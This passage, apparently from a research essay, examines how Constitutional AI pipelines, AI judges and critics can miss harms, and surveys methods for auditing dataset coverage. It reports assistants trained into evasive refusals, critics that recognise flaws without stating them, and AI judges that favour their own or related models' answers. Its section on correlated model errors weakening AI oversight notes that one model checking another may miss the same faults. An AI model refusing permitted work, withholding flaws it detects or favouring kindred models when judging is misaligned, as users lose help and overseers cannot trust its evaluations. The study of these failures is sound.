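Bai and colleagues used 182,831 test prompts. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them while trying to bait a model into saying something harmful, and a pretrained model generated the other 140,335 from a few examples. The walker isn't baiting anyone, so her question would belong with another 135,296 prompts, which crowdworkers wrote to test helpfulness. Bai and colleagues never applied the constitution to those prompts. They added the helpful model's answers to the training set without critique, and people chose which answers were more helpful.

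A human rater who knew about painless bites could still catch the mistake by preferring an answer that told the walker to go to hospital. If no prompt in either group mentions such a bite, no answer about one can be checked in a later step. The reinforcement learning stage added almost a million model-written prompts, and one might describe a painless bite, but the preference model would then have to score the answers without having been trained on a similar comparison.

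Anthropic's newer method could narrow the prompts in a different way. If a model writes conversations in which the constitution might matter, harms that the constitution doesn't mention seem less likely to come up. This is an inference from Anthropic's description of the method, which doesn't cover how the company checks the range of conversations.

### Principles that don't decide the case

Suppose that one of the test prompts does describe a painless bite, and that a judge must choose between the reassuring answer and one that says to go to hospital at once. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, provide a way to describe what the principles contribute to that choice. For each principle *c*, they record a preference:

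Pref(*c*) = 1 if the principle favours answer A, −1 if it favours answer B, and 0 if it favours neither

The principles agree if at least one favors an answer and none favors the other, and they conflict if two favor different answers. If every value is 0, they are indifferent, and the judge can choose either answer without violating a principle, so the label depends entirely on the judge's own leanings. For example, principles about racism, privacy and conspiracy theories would all be indifferent between the two snakebite answers.

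Buyl and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which answer each of 21 principles favoured in two public datasets of human preferences about safety. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs of answers, and agreed or were indifferent on the rest. Indifference doesn't prove that a principle is missing, because two answers can be equally good.

A developer might try to avoid gaps by using a principle broad enough to cover everything. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by giving a model a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model behaved quite well and detected harmful content better than one trained on human feedback, although more specific principles gave the developers finer control over particular behaviours. This is evidence that a principle can work on cases its writers never listed.

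The 2022 constitution also had broad wording, such as an instruction for the model to find anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" in its answer. This covers telling the walker to wait, which is dangerous. But the model has to recognise the danger, and a model that has never connected reassurance with delayed treatment may not. The gap is then no longer in the constitution but remains in the model that interprets it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related criticism that existing principles, such as one that asks for the "most worthwhile" response, give the model no clear guidance.

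Developers also remove principles. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical method from psychology to find groups of overlapping principles and keep the most informative ones. This cut a constitution from 58 principles to 15, and the resulting model still did well on safety tests and kept its ability to reason. A shorter list is also easier to check. But standard safety tests may contain no question like the walker's, so if one of the 43 discarded principles had covered her case, removing it would probably not have changed the scores.

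### What critics leave unsaid

The critique is the first step at which the pipeline could catch the reassuring answer. For each prompt, Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision and drew one of 16 principles at random for each round. If exactly one principle asked about delayed medical care, the chance of drawing it at least once would be:

1 − (15/16)⁴ ≈ 23%

The training set included revisions from all four rounds, so it would contain some written before that principle came up. Even if every later revision kept the correction, only about 15% of the revisions for such prompts would have it. The real figure could be higher, because a broader principle might lead to the same correction.

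Bai and colleagues noticed that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. With large models, harmlessness scores were almost the same whether or not the model wrote a critique before revising. The critique may therefore be a poor record of what the revision fixed.

A critic (a model that describes an answer's faults) may also fail to mention a fault it can detect. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained each model to summarise one aspect of a passage, estimate whether a summary had a flaw and describe the flaw. They then compared two ways of choosing between a pair of summaries. One used the model's estimates. The other used its critiques, with a person judging whether each critique described a real flaw and how serious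 the flaw was.

The estimates led to better choices than the critiques did, and this gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. The result is more convincing because the human check gave the critiques an advantage. It suggests that the models recognised flaws that they didn't put into words, though Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might also respond to clues such as writing style, which can indicate that a text probably has a flaw without showing what it is. The pattern appeared on a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and on a reading test.

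A critic might therefore rate the walker's answer as probably flawed but write only about its tone. If the pipeline keeps the critique and discards the rating, the revision step has no information about the suspected flaw.

Critics can still be very useful to people. In the same study, people found about 50% more faults in the summaries when they had model-written critiques. Some of the faults were omissions. One critique was that a summary of a story's setting left out the fact that the story took place in a video game. The critic could spot this because it had the story to compare with the summary.

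OpenAI later tested critics on a harder task, finding bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find them. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than other contractors who reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the libraries.

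"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" describes running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of it not about code, that a first human rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly low ratings. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% refers only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but they show that human-approved alignment data contained faults that a critic could find.

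CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors working with it invented fewer problems than it did alone, and wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working without it. McAleese and colleagues didn't train an assistant on the corrected data, because this would have been too expensive. They warn that critics may introduce new biases, and that a consistent bias in the labels could make the trained model worse.

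The study measured how often critics caught bugs that someone had deliberately hidden and described, so every bug was of a kind someone had already thought of. Its results don't show how well critics catch harms that nobody has thought to test for.

### Feedback from a judge that lacks the context

A critic may also lack the material it needs to recognise a fault. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't include the cost. A judge that read only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, the same judge noticed that one of them included a price range.

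Using a better model as the judge did little to make up for missing source material. Among three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, the best judge without the source material scored 0.587 at spotting unsupported claims, while the weakest judge with it scored 0.775. Guessing would score 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues then tested what happens when a model revises its work on the judge's advice. Their main test, IFEval, consists of instructions that a program can check, such as limits on length. The judge listed the faults in each answer, and the model then revised its answer. An informed judge saw both the instruction and the answer, while an uninformed judge saw only the answer. In other conditions, the model received either just a request to revise or an accurate list of the requirements it had failed. The researchers repeated the test with factual questions (HaluEval) and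 school maths problems (GSM8K). The table shows the percentage of requirements met or answers correct after one round of revision.

| Feedback | IFEval | HaluEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Request to revise only | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Accurate list of failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, feedback from the uninformed judge was worse than no feedback. With it, the model fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 it had already met. When simply asked to revise, the model fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the model broke the other 146 while changing something else. In a separate run with 300 of the answers, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round of uninformed feedback, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three.

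The harm was less clear on the other two tests. On HaluEval, the uninformed judge's feedback and the bare request to revise lowered the score by similar amounts. On GSM8K, the drop from uninformed feedback could be due to chance, and the bare request lowered the score much more. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check its work by rereading an instruction but has nothing new to consult once it has finished a calculation.

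The IFEval condition is also extreme, because few developers would hide the whole task from a judge. The researchers therefore tried a more realistic version, in which the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as if the developer had given those in separate instructions. The score still fell by 8 points. Uninformed feedback had similar effects when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge, lowering scores on all three tests. Informed feedback from that model raised all three scores, so the benefit of informed feedback depends more on the choice of judge than the harm of uninformed feedback does.

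These experiments concern feedback while a model is in use, and the researchers didn't train any model on the revised answers. Constitutional AI has a similar revision loop, but its output does become training data. Suppose a medical developer's policy is to send anyone with a suspected snakebite to hospital, and a critic without that policy reviews a correct answer to the walker. The critic might criticize the answer as alarmist, and the revision could then remove the advice that would have saved her. A student model would probably learn from such revisions, but the study provides no direct evidence of this.

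### From labels to a trained assistant

Preference labelling is another chance to catch the reassuring answer. The judge compares two answers from the same model, so it can favour a hospital recommendation only if at least one answer contains one. If the model recommends hospital 5% of the time, only about 10% of pairs include such an answer.

Even then, the principle matters. Bai and colleagues again drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, and they used the judge's probabilities as the label. Imagine that a single principle covers delayed treatment, and that under this principle the judge gives the reassuring answer a probability of 0.10. The other 15 are irrelevant, but the judge slightly prefers the reassuring answer's friendly tone and gives it 0.55. The average label is then:

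(15 × 0.55 + 0.10) / 16 ≈ 0.52

The preference model would learn to favour the wrong answer slightly, despite the relevant principle. If the judge were neutral under the 15 irrelevant principles, the average would be about 0.48, and the preference model would lean towards the hospital answer. A small bias under the irrelevant principles can therefore outweigh the relevant one.

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight bias in the preference model into a consistent pattern in the assistant's answers. Bai and colleagues found that assistants trained for too long became too harsh, or answered most provocative prompts with stock phrases such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". They made the labels less extreme and rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They could do this because the phrases were visible in the answers, whereas an omission,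 such as a missing warning about painless bites, leaves no comparable sign in the output.

Adding the right principle may not be enough either. When Kyrychenko and colleagues tested a trained model on individual principles, it did well on those about what to avoid but struggled with those about what to do. Yet when they had used principles to choose between existing answers, the positively worded ones matched human preferences better. A principle such as "choose the response that urges prompt treatment" might therefore look good during design but have little effect after training.

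### Trying a different set of rules

If a constitution misses a harm, another set of rules might cover it. In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) compared the 2022 constitution with articles of the French penal code. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort provocative prompts into five legal themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud and abuse of vulnerable people. Three models then answered 1,000 of these prompts and revised their answers, either in four rounds with the constitution or in one round with the articles for the relevant theme. GPT-5 was the main judge of which answers were still harmful.

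| Model | Before revision | After the constitution | After the legal articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

The legal articles left less harmful content in every case, and this result held with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a second judge. For the Mistral model, the published test statistic implies that the articles alone succeeded on roughly 215 prompts and the constitution alone on roughly 140. The two sets of rules seem to have caught partly different things, although two runs with the same rules would also differ on some prompts.

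It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the law. Another model had identified the type of risk before the articles were added, and the revision instructions were longer and stricter. A developer could add both to an ordinary constitution. The study also tested only critique and revision, without training a model on the results.

Before the test, Delage and colleagues removed the prompts that fell outside the five themes, about a fifth of the total, so the comparison contains no evidence about other harms. The removed prompts covered subjects such as assisted murder and false historical events. The walker's question also fits none of the themes, so the method would have given the critic no article to apply. The researchers accept that a constitution covers a wider range of harms and describe the two approaches as complementary.

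### Why a second model may miss the same fault

A developer could also ask a second model to check the first one's judgements. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If each misses a fraction *m* of faults, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the fraction that both miss is:

*m*² + *ρ* · *m*(1 − *m*)

If two models each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, 13.6% get past both. With a correlation of 1, the second model catches nothing that the first missed.

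Different language models tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that, on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The figure would be 33% if each question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they differed in both.

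Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models improve. They measured similarity by the overlap in mistakes, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. When a stronger model trained on a weaker one's labels, it gained more if the two models knew different things. A second model is therefore more useful if it differs from the first, but choosing one from a different company only weakly ensures that it does.

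Questions with answer keys may not be a good guide to judgements about harm, where shared values also matter. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally ranked the 21 principles in a similar order when principles conflicted, although three different companies built them. The study also shows that checking a model against itself can be misleading. When the principles agreed, GPT-4o went against them in less than 1% of cases, but it had also decided what each principle favoured.

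A related problem arises when the judge is connected to the model that wrote the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same small model on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had these three models judge the resulting students. Judges often favoured the student trained on their answers. The researchers score this as the percentage by which a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds the average of its win rates under both judges. For example, a student that wins 60% of comparisons under its related judge and 40% under the other has an average of 50%. Its score is 20%, because 60 is a fifth higher than 50. The published score averages the results for the two students.

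For students based on a Mistral model, the table shows how the score varied with the judge's relationship to the model that wrote the data.

| Connection | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero for the GPT-4o and Llama pair, so the effect wasn't universal. Much of it seems to come from style, since the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their stylistic habits. The judges were also poor at recognising their own students' answers, so a developer can't rely on a judge to reveal the connection.

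Judges also tend to favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. Li and colleagues compared this with judges' bias towards models trained on related models' answers, using a public leaderboard with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 ranked one place higher there than on a leaderboard based on human votes, while three Vicuna models, which had learned from related models' answers, ranked 1.33 places higher on average. Four models are too few to establish which bias is stronger. Neither measure counts the faults that a judge misses. But a judge that favours an assistant's style may give it a good score, which gives the developer less reason to look for what its answers leave out.

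### What has been shown in trained models

The strongest evidence that preference data can teach a model to withhold answers comes from data labelled by humans. Anthropic's earlier assistants often refused to discuss sensitive subjects, which Bai and colleagues attribute to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers. A model that judges answers in place of crowdworkers could presumably have the same effect.

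In the preference leakage experiments, student models that learned from GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between pairs of answers had a leakage score of 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that learned to imitate those models' answers. Some of the labelling model's preferences seem to reach the student through labels, but much less than through written text. This result comes from one pair of students, and it concerns a preference that was present in the labels, whereas the walker's case depends on something missing from them.

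Other kinds of training data provide closer parallels. Student models learned to draw floating cups from pictures that an image verifier had wrongly accepted, and a few censored examples taught a model to censor its answers about Taiwan. Both datasets contained examples of the fault. By contrast, an assistant that learns only from polite answers to other questions has no example of the mistake that could harm the walker, and none that corrects it.

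Bai and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of a missing principle in alignment data when they varied the number of principles used to revise answers. The number did not significantly affect how harmless the revised answers were, as scored by a preference model trained on human judgements. But the scores were averaged over many prompts, so the average could stay the same even if the revisions got worse on one rare harm. The experiment also measured the revisions rather than an assistant trained on them.

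The claim that a harm missing from the constitution leads to a gap in the trained assistant is an inference, but a plausible one, because the prompts, critiques and labels all depend on the same principles or the same model. A direct test would train two assistants on data from constitutions that differ by one principle, then compare their answers to questions that the principle covers. People, or a judge unrelated to either assistant, would have to score the answers.

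### The case for AI feedback

Human feedback has gaps too, and AI feedback makes some of them easier to avoid, partly because a model can review far more answers than people can. At the contractors' pace of 50 minutes per code review, one person would need about 76 working years to write a single critique for each of the 182,831 test prompts. Most of those answers would be quicker to review than code, but no developer could afford four careful human critiques of each. A model can also cover many more unusual prompts, if somebody includes them.

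Some models also apply principles more consistently than people do. Buyl and colleagues examined two datasets and found that when every principle that favoured an answer favoured the same one, human raters chose the other answer in 28.9% and 14.4% of cases. The figures were 9.3% and 6.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but 66.1% and 48.2% for a small Llama model, so the advantage depends on the model. The judgements about which answer each principle favoured came from GPT-4o, so part of Claude's lead over the human raters may reflect an interpretation it shares with GPT-4o. Consistency is useful when the principles are right, but a consistent model also repeats its mistakes throughout the dataset.

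The principles can also produce behaviour that human labels had discouraged. The assistant that Bai and colleagues trained was almost never evasive. It usually discussed sensitive subjects and explained its objections, and crowdworkers judged it less harmful than assistants trained on human labels about harm.

A written constitution is also much easier to inspect than tens of thousands of human choices. A doctor could read 16 principles in a few minutes and notice that none concerns delayed treatment. The developer could then add one that does and have the model relabel every comparison. Human labels are harder to update. When Bai and colleagues wanted less evasive answers, they gave crowdworkers new instructions for comparing the finished assistants. But the human-trained assistants had already learned from the old labels, which probably rewarded evasiveness.

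## How coverage audits look for what is missing, and how gaps are closed

A coverage audit is a systematic search for what a dataset or model lacks, measured against a reference outside it. A doctor who reads 16 written principles and notices that none concerns delayed treatment has done a small audit, with her own medical knowledge as the reference. Nobody can read a million training documents that way, so auditors count, compare and sample them, and test the student model trained on them.

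### Checks against a list

The simplest audit starts from a list of what the data should cover. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) describes how to do this for several attributes at once. The auditor supplies labelled data, the attributes of interest and a minimum count, and a program reports the combinations of attribute values that have too few items. Asudeh and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 30, in line with survey practice, where a minor subgroup needs 20 to 50 people.

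Suppose a developer has 927 synthetic documents about snakebites and labels each with a region and the patient's age.

| Region | Adults | Children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 140 | 22 | 162 |
| Americas | 410 | 65 | 475 |
| Asia | 230 | 41 | 271 |
| Oceania | 19 | 0 | 19 |

With a minimum of 30, the program reports two gaps: Oceania, and children in Africa. It doesn't list adults and children in Oceania separately, because the whole region falls short. Asudeh and colleagues call each reported gap a maximal uncovered pattern, which is a combination with too few items when every broader combination containing it has enough. Reporting only these patterns keeps the report short enough for a person to read.

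Eleven more documents from Oceania and eight about African children would close both gaps. Bringing every cell up to 30 documents would take 49. When there are many attributes, one new document can count towards several gaps, and the smallest sufficient set takes too long to compute exactly. Asudeh and colleagues therefore use an approximation that repeatedly adds whichever item fills the most remaining gaps. They tried the approach on criminal records of the kind courts use to predict reoffending. A classifier with acceptable accuracy on a random test set did badly on minority groups, and adding data for the combinations with few records improved it.

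Ten attributes with four values each give more than a million combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 documents must leave nearly all of them empty. Someone who knows the subject has to choose the attributes, rule out impossible combinations and decide how fine the divisions need to be.

That choice is also the method's main weakness. The table has no column for whether the bite hurt, so if all 927 documents describe painful bites, the program doesn't report that painless ones are missing. Wrong labels can also hide a gap, for instance if the model that assigns them files every document that doesn't name a place under the Americas. The program counts documents without checking their accuracy, so 30 documents that name the wrong antivenom are enough to make a cell look covered.

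### Comparison with human data

An auditor can find subjects that nobody thought to list by comparing a set of human documents with a set of synthetic ones. The auditor converts each document into an embedding, so that documents with similar meanings become nearby points, and then looks for human documents that have no synthetic neighbour.

One common measure, recall, draws a ball around each synthetic document, just large enough to reach that document's *k*-th nearest synthetic neighbour (*k* is often 5). Recall is the share of human documents that fall inside at least one ball. Naeem and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, point out that this can overstate a generator's coverage. Generators tend to produce some outliers whose nearest neighbours are far away, so the balls around them are very large and include human documents that no synthetic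 document resembles.

Naeem and colleagues therefore draw the balls around the human documents instead, each reaching to the *k*-th nearest human neighbour. They call the resulting measure coverage, in a narrower sense than the general one:

coverage = human documents with a synthetic document in their ball / all human documents

If 40 of 1,000 human documents about snakebites concern painless bites, and only those 40 have no synthetic document in their balls, coverage is 96% even though none of the documents about painless bites is covered. The list of those 40 documents is more useful than the score, and a doctor could read them in an afternoon.

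The measure works less well for the rarest cases. If only three of the human documents concern painless bites and *k* is 5, each one's ball extends to ordinary snakebite documents. Synthetic documents about ordinary bites probably lie there as well, so the three count as covered. A smaller *k* helps but makes the measure more sensitive to chance. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) notes that a few synthetic items can cover a dense region by lying in many balls at once, and that adding more there may not change the score. A subject with a handful of synthetic documents can therefore have the same coverage as one with thousands.

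Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar tested six measures of this kind, and six that score realism, on simple artificial data where they knew what the result should be (*Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, 2025). In one check, the synthetic data lacked nine of the ten clusters in the real data. Every measure failed many of the checks, often failing to measure the basic property it was designed for. The tests mostly used numerical data, so the failures may differ on text embeddings, but a single score is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

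An auditor can also cluster all the documents and look for clusters that contain human documents but no synthetic ones. A person can name such a cluster and ask the teacher to write documents for it. But a cluster called "snakebites" would probably contain documents about both painful and painless bites, because the two kinds share most of their words.

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for finer distinctions inside a language model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable pattern. They record which task-relevant features become active in a large reference set and which become active in the dataset being audited. The gap consists of the features that are active only in the reference set. The share of features a dataset covered correlated with performance after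 training (0.95), and the features were a better guide to what new data to add than clusters of ordinary embeddings.

The method can only report a gap if the autoencoder has a feature for it. A model that never learned to connect painless bites with danger may have no feature for that connection. Another language model also selects which features are relevant to the task, and this selection can introduce further gaps.

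Human reference data has its own omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind. A synthetic note that left out the same facts would match its human reference perfectly.

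### Estimates from items that appear once

Good–Turing estimation uses only a sample from the teacher, so it needs no list and no human data. The auditor sorts the sample into categories and counts the singletons, which are categories that appear exactly once. The number of singletons divided by the sample size estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next document belongs to a new category. With 300 singletons in 10,000 documents, that probability is about 3%.

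The estimate works because rare topics that just made it into the sample indicate how many just missed it. After *n* independent draws, a topic with probability *pᵢ* adds *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. It appears exactly once with probability *npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, so its expected contribution to the share of singletons is:

*npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹ / *n* = *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹

The two expressions differ only by a factor of 1 − *pᵢ*, which is close to 1 for a rare topic. In the earlier example, where a teacher spreads half its output over 10,000 rare topics, a sample of 10,000 documents should contain about 3,030 singletons. That gives an estimate of 30%, the same as the true missing mass.

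Kalai and colleagues cite a guarantee on the error. With probability at least 1 − *γ*, the estimate is within this distance of the true missing mass:

1/*n* + 2.42 · √(ln(4/*γ*) / *n*)

For 10,000 documents and 95% confidence, the distance is about 5 percentage points, so an estimate of 3% guarantees only that the missing mass is below about 8%. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, and typical errors are much smaller. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate stayed close to the true missing mass for two artificial distributions and varied less as the sample grew.

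The draws have to be independent. In the earlier example with 100 documents from each of 100 seeds, no subject appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even if the seeds omit most of medicine. Counting each seed as a single draw avoids this mistake.

The result also depends on how finely the auditor divides the data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from categories with no examples to categories with too few. In data from wearable motion sensors, they split 14 activities into 78 categories by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, which raised the share of the data in thinly covered categories. An even finer division put about 95% of the probability in categories with fewer than five examples. They found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis and take the agreement as a sign that the method is general, but a high figure is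 hard to avoid when so few admissions are spread over so many diagnoses. An auditor can make almost any dataset look full or empty by choosing broader or narrower categories, so the auditor should divide the data where a missing category would cause harm.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a smoothed version of the method to estimate how much language models know but haven't yet said. They asked nine models for 20 mathematical theorems 30,000 times, and for 50 human diseases 3,000 times. They kept the names that matched outside databases, merged synonyms and counted how often each item appeared. From those counts they estimated how many new items would turn up in 100 times as many further answers. The seen knowledge ratio is:

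items seen / (items seen + estimated unseen items)

The table shows four of the results.

| Model | Items | Seen | Estimated total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Theorems | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | Theorems | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 70B | Diseases | 1,777 | 7,564 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Diseases | 763 | 763 | 1.00 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total because more of its theorems were rare. When the researchers hid part of their sample and predicted what it contained, the predictions were accurate. The totals in the table are much less certain, because they extrapolate to 100 times the observed data, while those tests extrapolated to at most three times.

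In the last row, the Qwen model had named only about 6% of the disease database's 11,872 entries, yet the ratio of 1.00 suggests that further sampling would produce no new diseases. The ratio doesn't show whether the model never learned the others or knows many of them and would describe them when asked by name.

Good–Turing estimation measures what a teacher could still produce from the same prompt and settings. It cannot measure what the teacher will never produce, because a topic with zero probability never appears as a singleton. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) makes a similar distinction for systems that repeatedly generate, verify and retrain. In that setting, the estimate diagnoses repetition within one batch, but the probability of valid items that the system has never found determines its long-term progress.

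A low estimate can itself be a sign of missing material. Li, Xin and colleagues saw fewer theorems, and estimated a lower total, when they reduced the temperature or truncated unlikely tokens. Settings that remove rare material also remove singletons (items that appear only once), which can make a narrow dataset look nearly complete.

### Tests of the trained student

The auditor has to test the student as well as inspect the dataset, because the student may not learn a subject the dataset covers, or may know one it lacks. For each test question, the auditor can list the facts that a good answer must contain. If the question describes a walker whose snakebite barely hurts, the essential fact is that she must go to hospital now. The auditor then counts how many of the required facts each answer includes to find which answers have gaps.

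*Beyond Omission* (2026) used this method to compare three models in Bengali and English. It treats a fact as critical if leaving it out would by itself create a material risk or defeat the task. The main count of critical omissions did not differ between the languages, but the two open-weight models scored clearly lower in Bengali on coverage and success. An answer can mention a required fact but get it wrong or state only half of it. Auditors should therefore record whether each fact is correct, wrong or absent, since a count of absences alone would have missed the Bengali deficit.

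Tests with fixed questions also miss refusals that nobody expected. Rager and colleagues automated the search for subjects that a model refuses to discuss. Their program collects sensitive subjects from the model, uses each one to find others, and removes duplicates. The model then writes six requests about each subject and responds to them. If it refuses at least half, the program records the subject as refused.

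In a test on Tülu 3, an open model whose published training data covers 36 kinds of request to refuse, the program found 83% of those kinds within 1,000 prompts. Asking the model directly what it refuses found 77% with fewer prompts, so the program added little there. It was more useful for DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter model, where it found politically sensitive Chinese subjects that direct questions had not revealed.

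The way the program tested for refusal also affected which refusals it found. An early version put each subject into a simple question, such as what the model thinks of it. This caught refusals about fraud but missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as a request for the model's personal preferences.

The search finds only withheld behaviour, and only on subjects that the model can name. It doesn't detect a student that never learned about painless bites, because that student answers the walker's question badly instead of refusing it. It also doesn't flag a model that replies with a one-sided official account.

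### Asking a model what is missing

It would take much less work to give a model the dataset and ask what it lacks. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested an easier version of this task. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked for the missing lines. Each model's score combines the share of missing lines it found with the share of its reported lines that were actually missing.

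| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 38.7% | 29.5% | 23.1% | 30.4% |

Models found added lines far more easily than missing ones. Three models that scored between 30% and 74% on missing lines of poetry scored about 99.5% when the researchers inserted lines from another text. Fu and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the attention mechanism. A model uses attention to look up relevant parts of its input, and a deleted line leaves nothing to look up. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This supports their explanation but doesn't help auditors find gaps,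 because they would need to know where the gaps were to mark them.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't reliably show how well current models can compare two texts. Two studies from August 2026 used newer models on tasks closer to a real audit.

Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was complete and accurate as far as they could establish. The other lacked a fact from the consultation or contained an added or altered one. They tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model with extended reasoning switched off. Given both notes, the judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Given a single note, the best design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones. New wording,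 repeated votes and automatic rewriting of the prompt didn't make the judges usable.

Asking the model to check for particular facts, rather than whether anything was missing, helped more. In one version, a model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checked the note for each one. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same two steps and more room to reason flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. The single prompt still missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions, and neither version could handle a fact that the note still mentioned under another heading.

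*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models review answer keys. GPT-5.1 was given a simple rule, such as that a word must contain a double letter, 15 words to apply it to, and a key that was complete, had wrong words added or had correct words removed. It caught 94% of the wrong words and restored 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed deletions from 64% of the complete keys and additions to 54% of them. After accounting for these false alarms, it did better than its false-alarm rate by 30 points for wrong words and 9 points for missing ones, and the 9-point difference could be chance. When the task was to list synonyms, it proposed additions to complete keys more often than it restored missing words.

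Extended reasoning helps a lot when a model can check every candidate against a rule. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's score for compiling such word lists from scratch rose from 0.67 to 0.98. On a harder task, writing tests that accept every correct program and no incorrect one, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.65 to 0.86 but didn't help GPT-5.1. Auditing a medical dataset is more like the harder task, because no simple rule generates the list of everything a walker might need to know.

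### Why the auditor should not be a relative of the teacher

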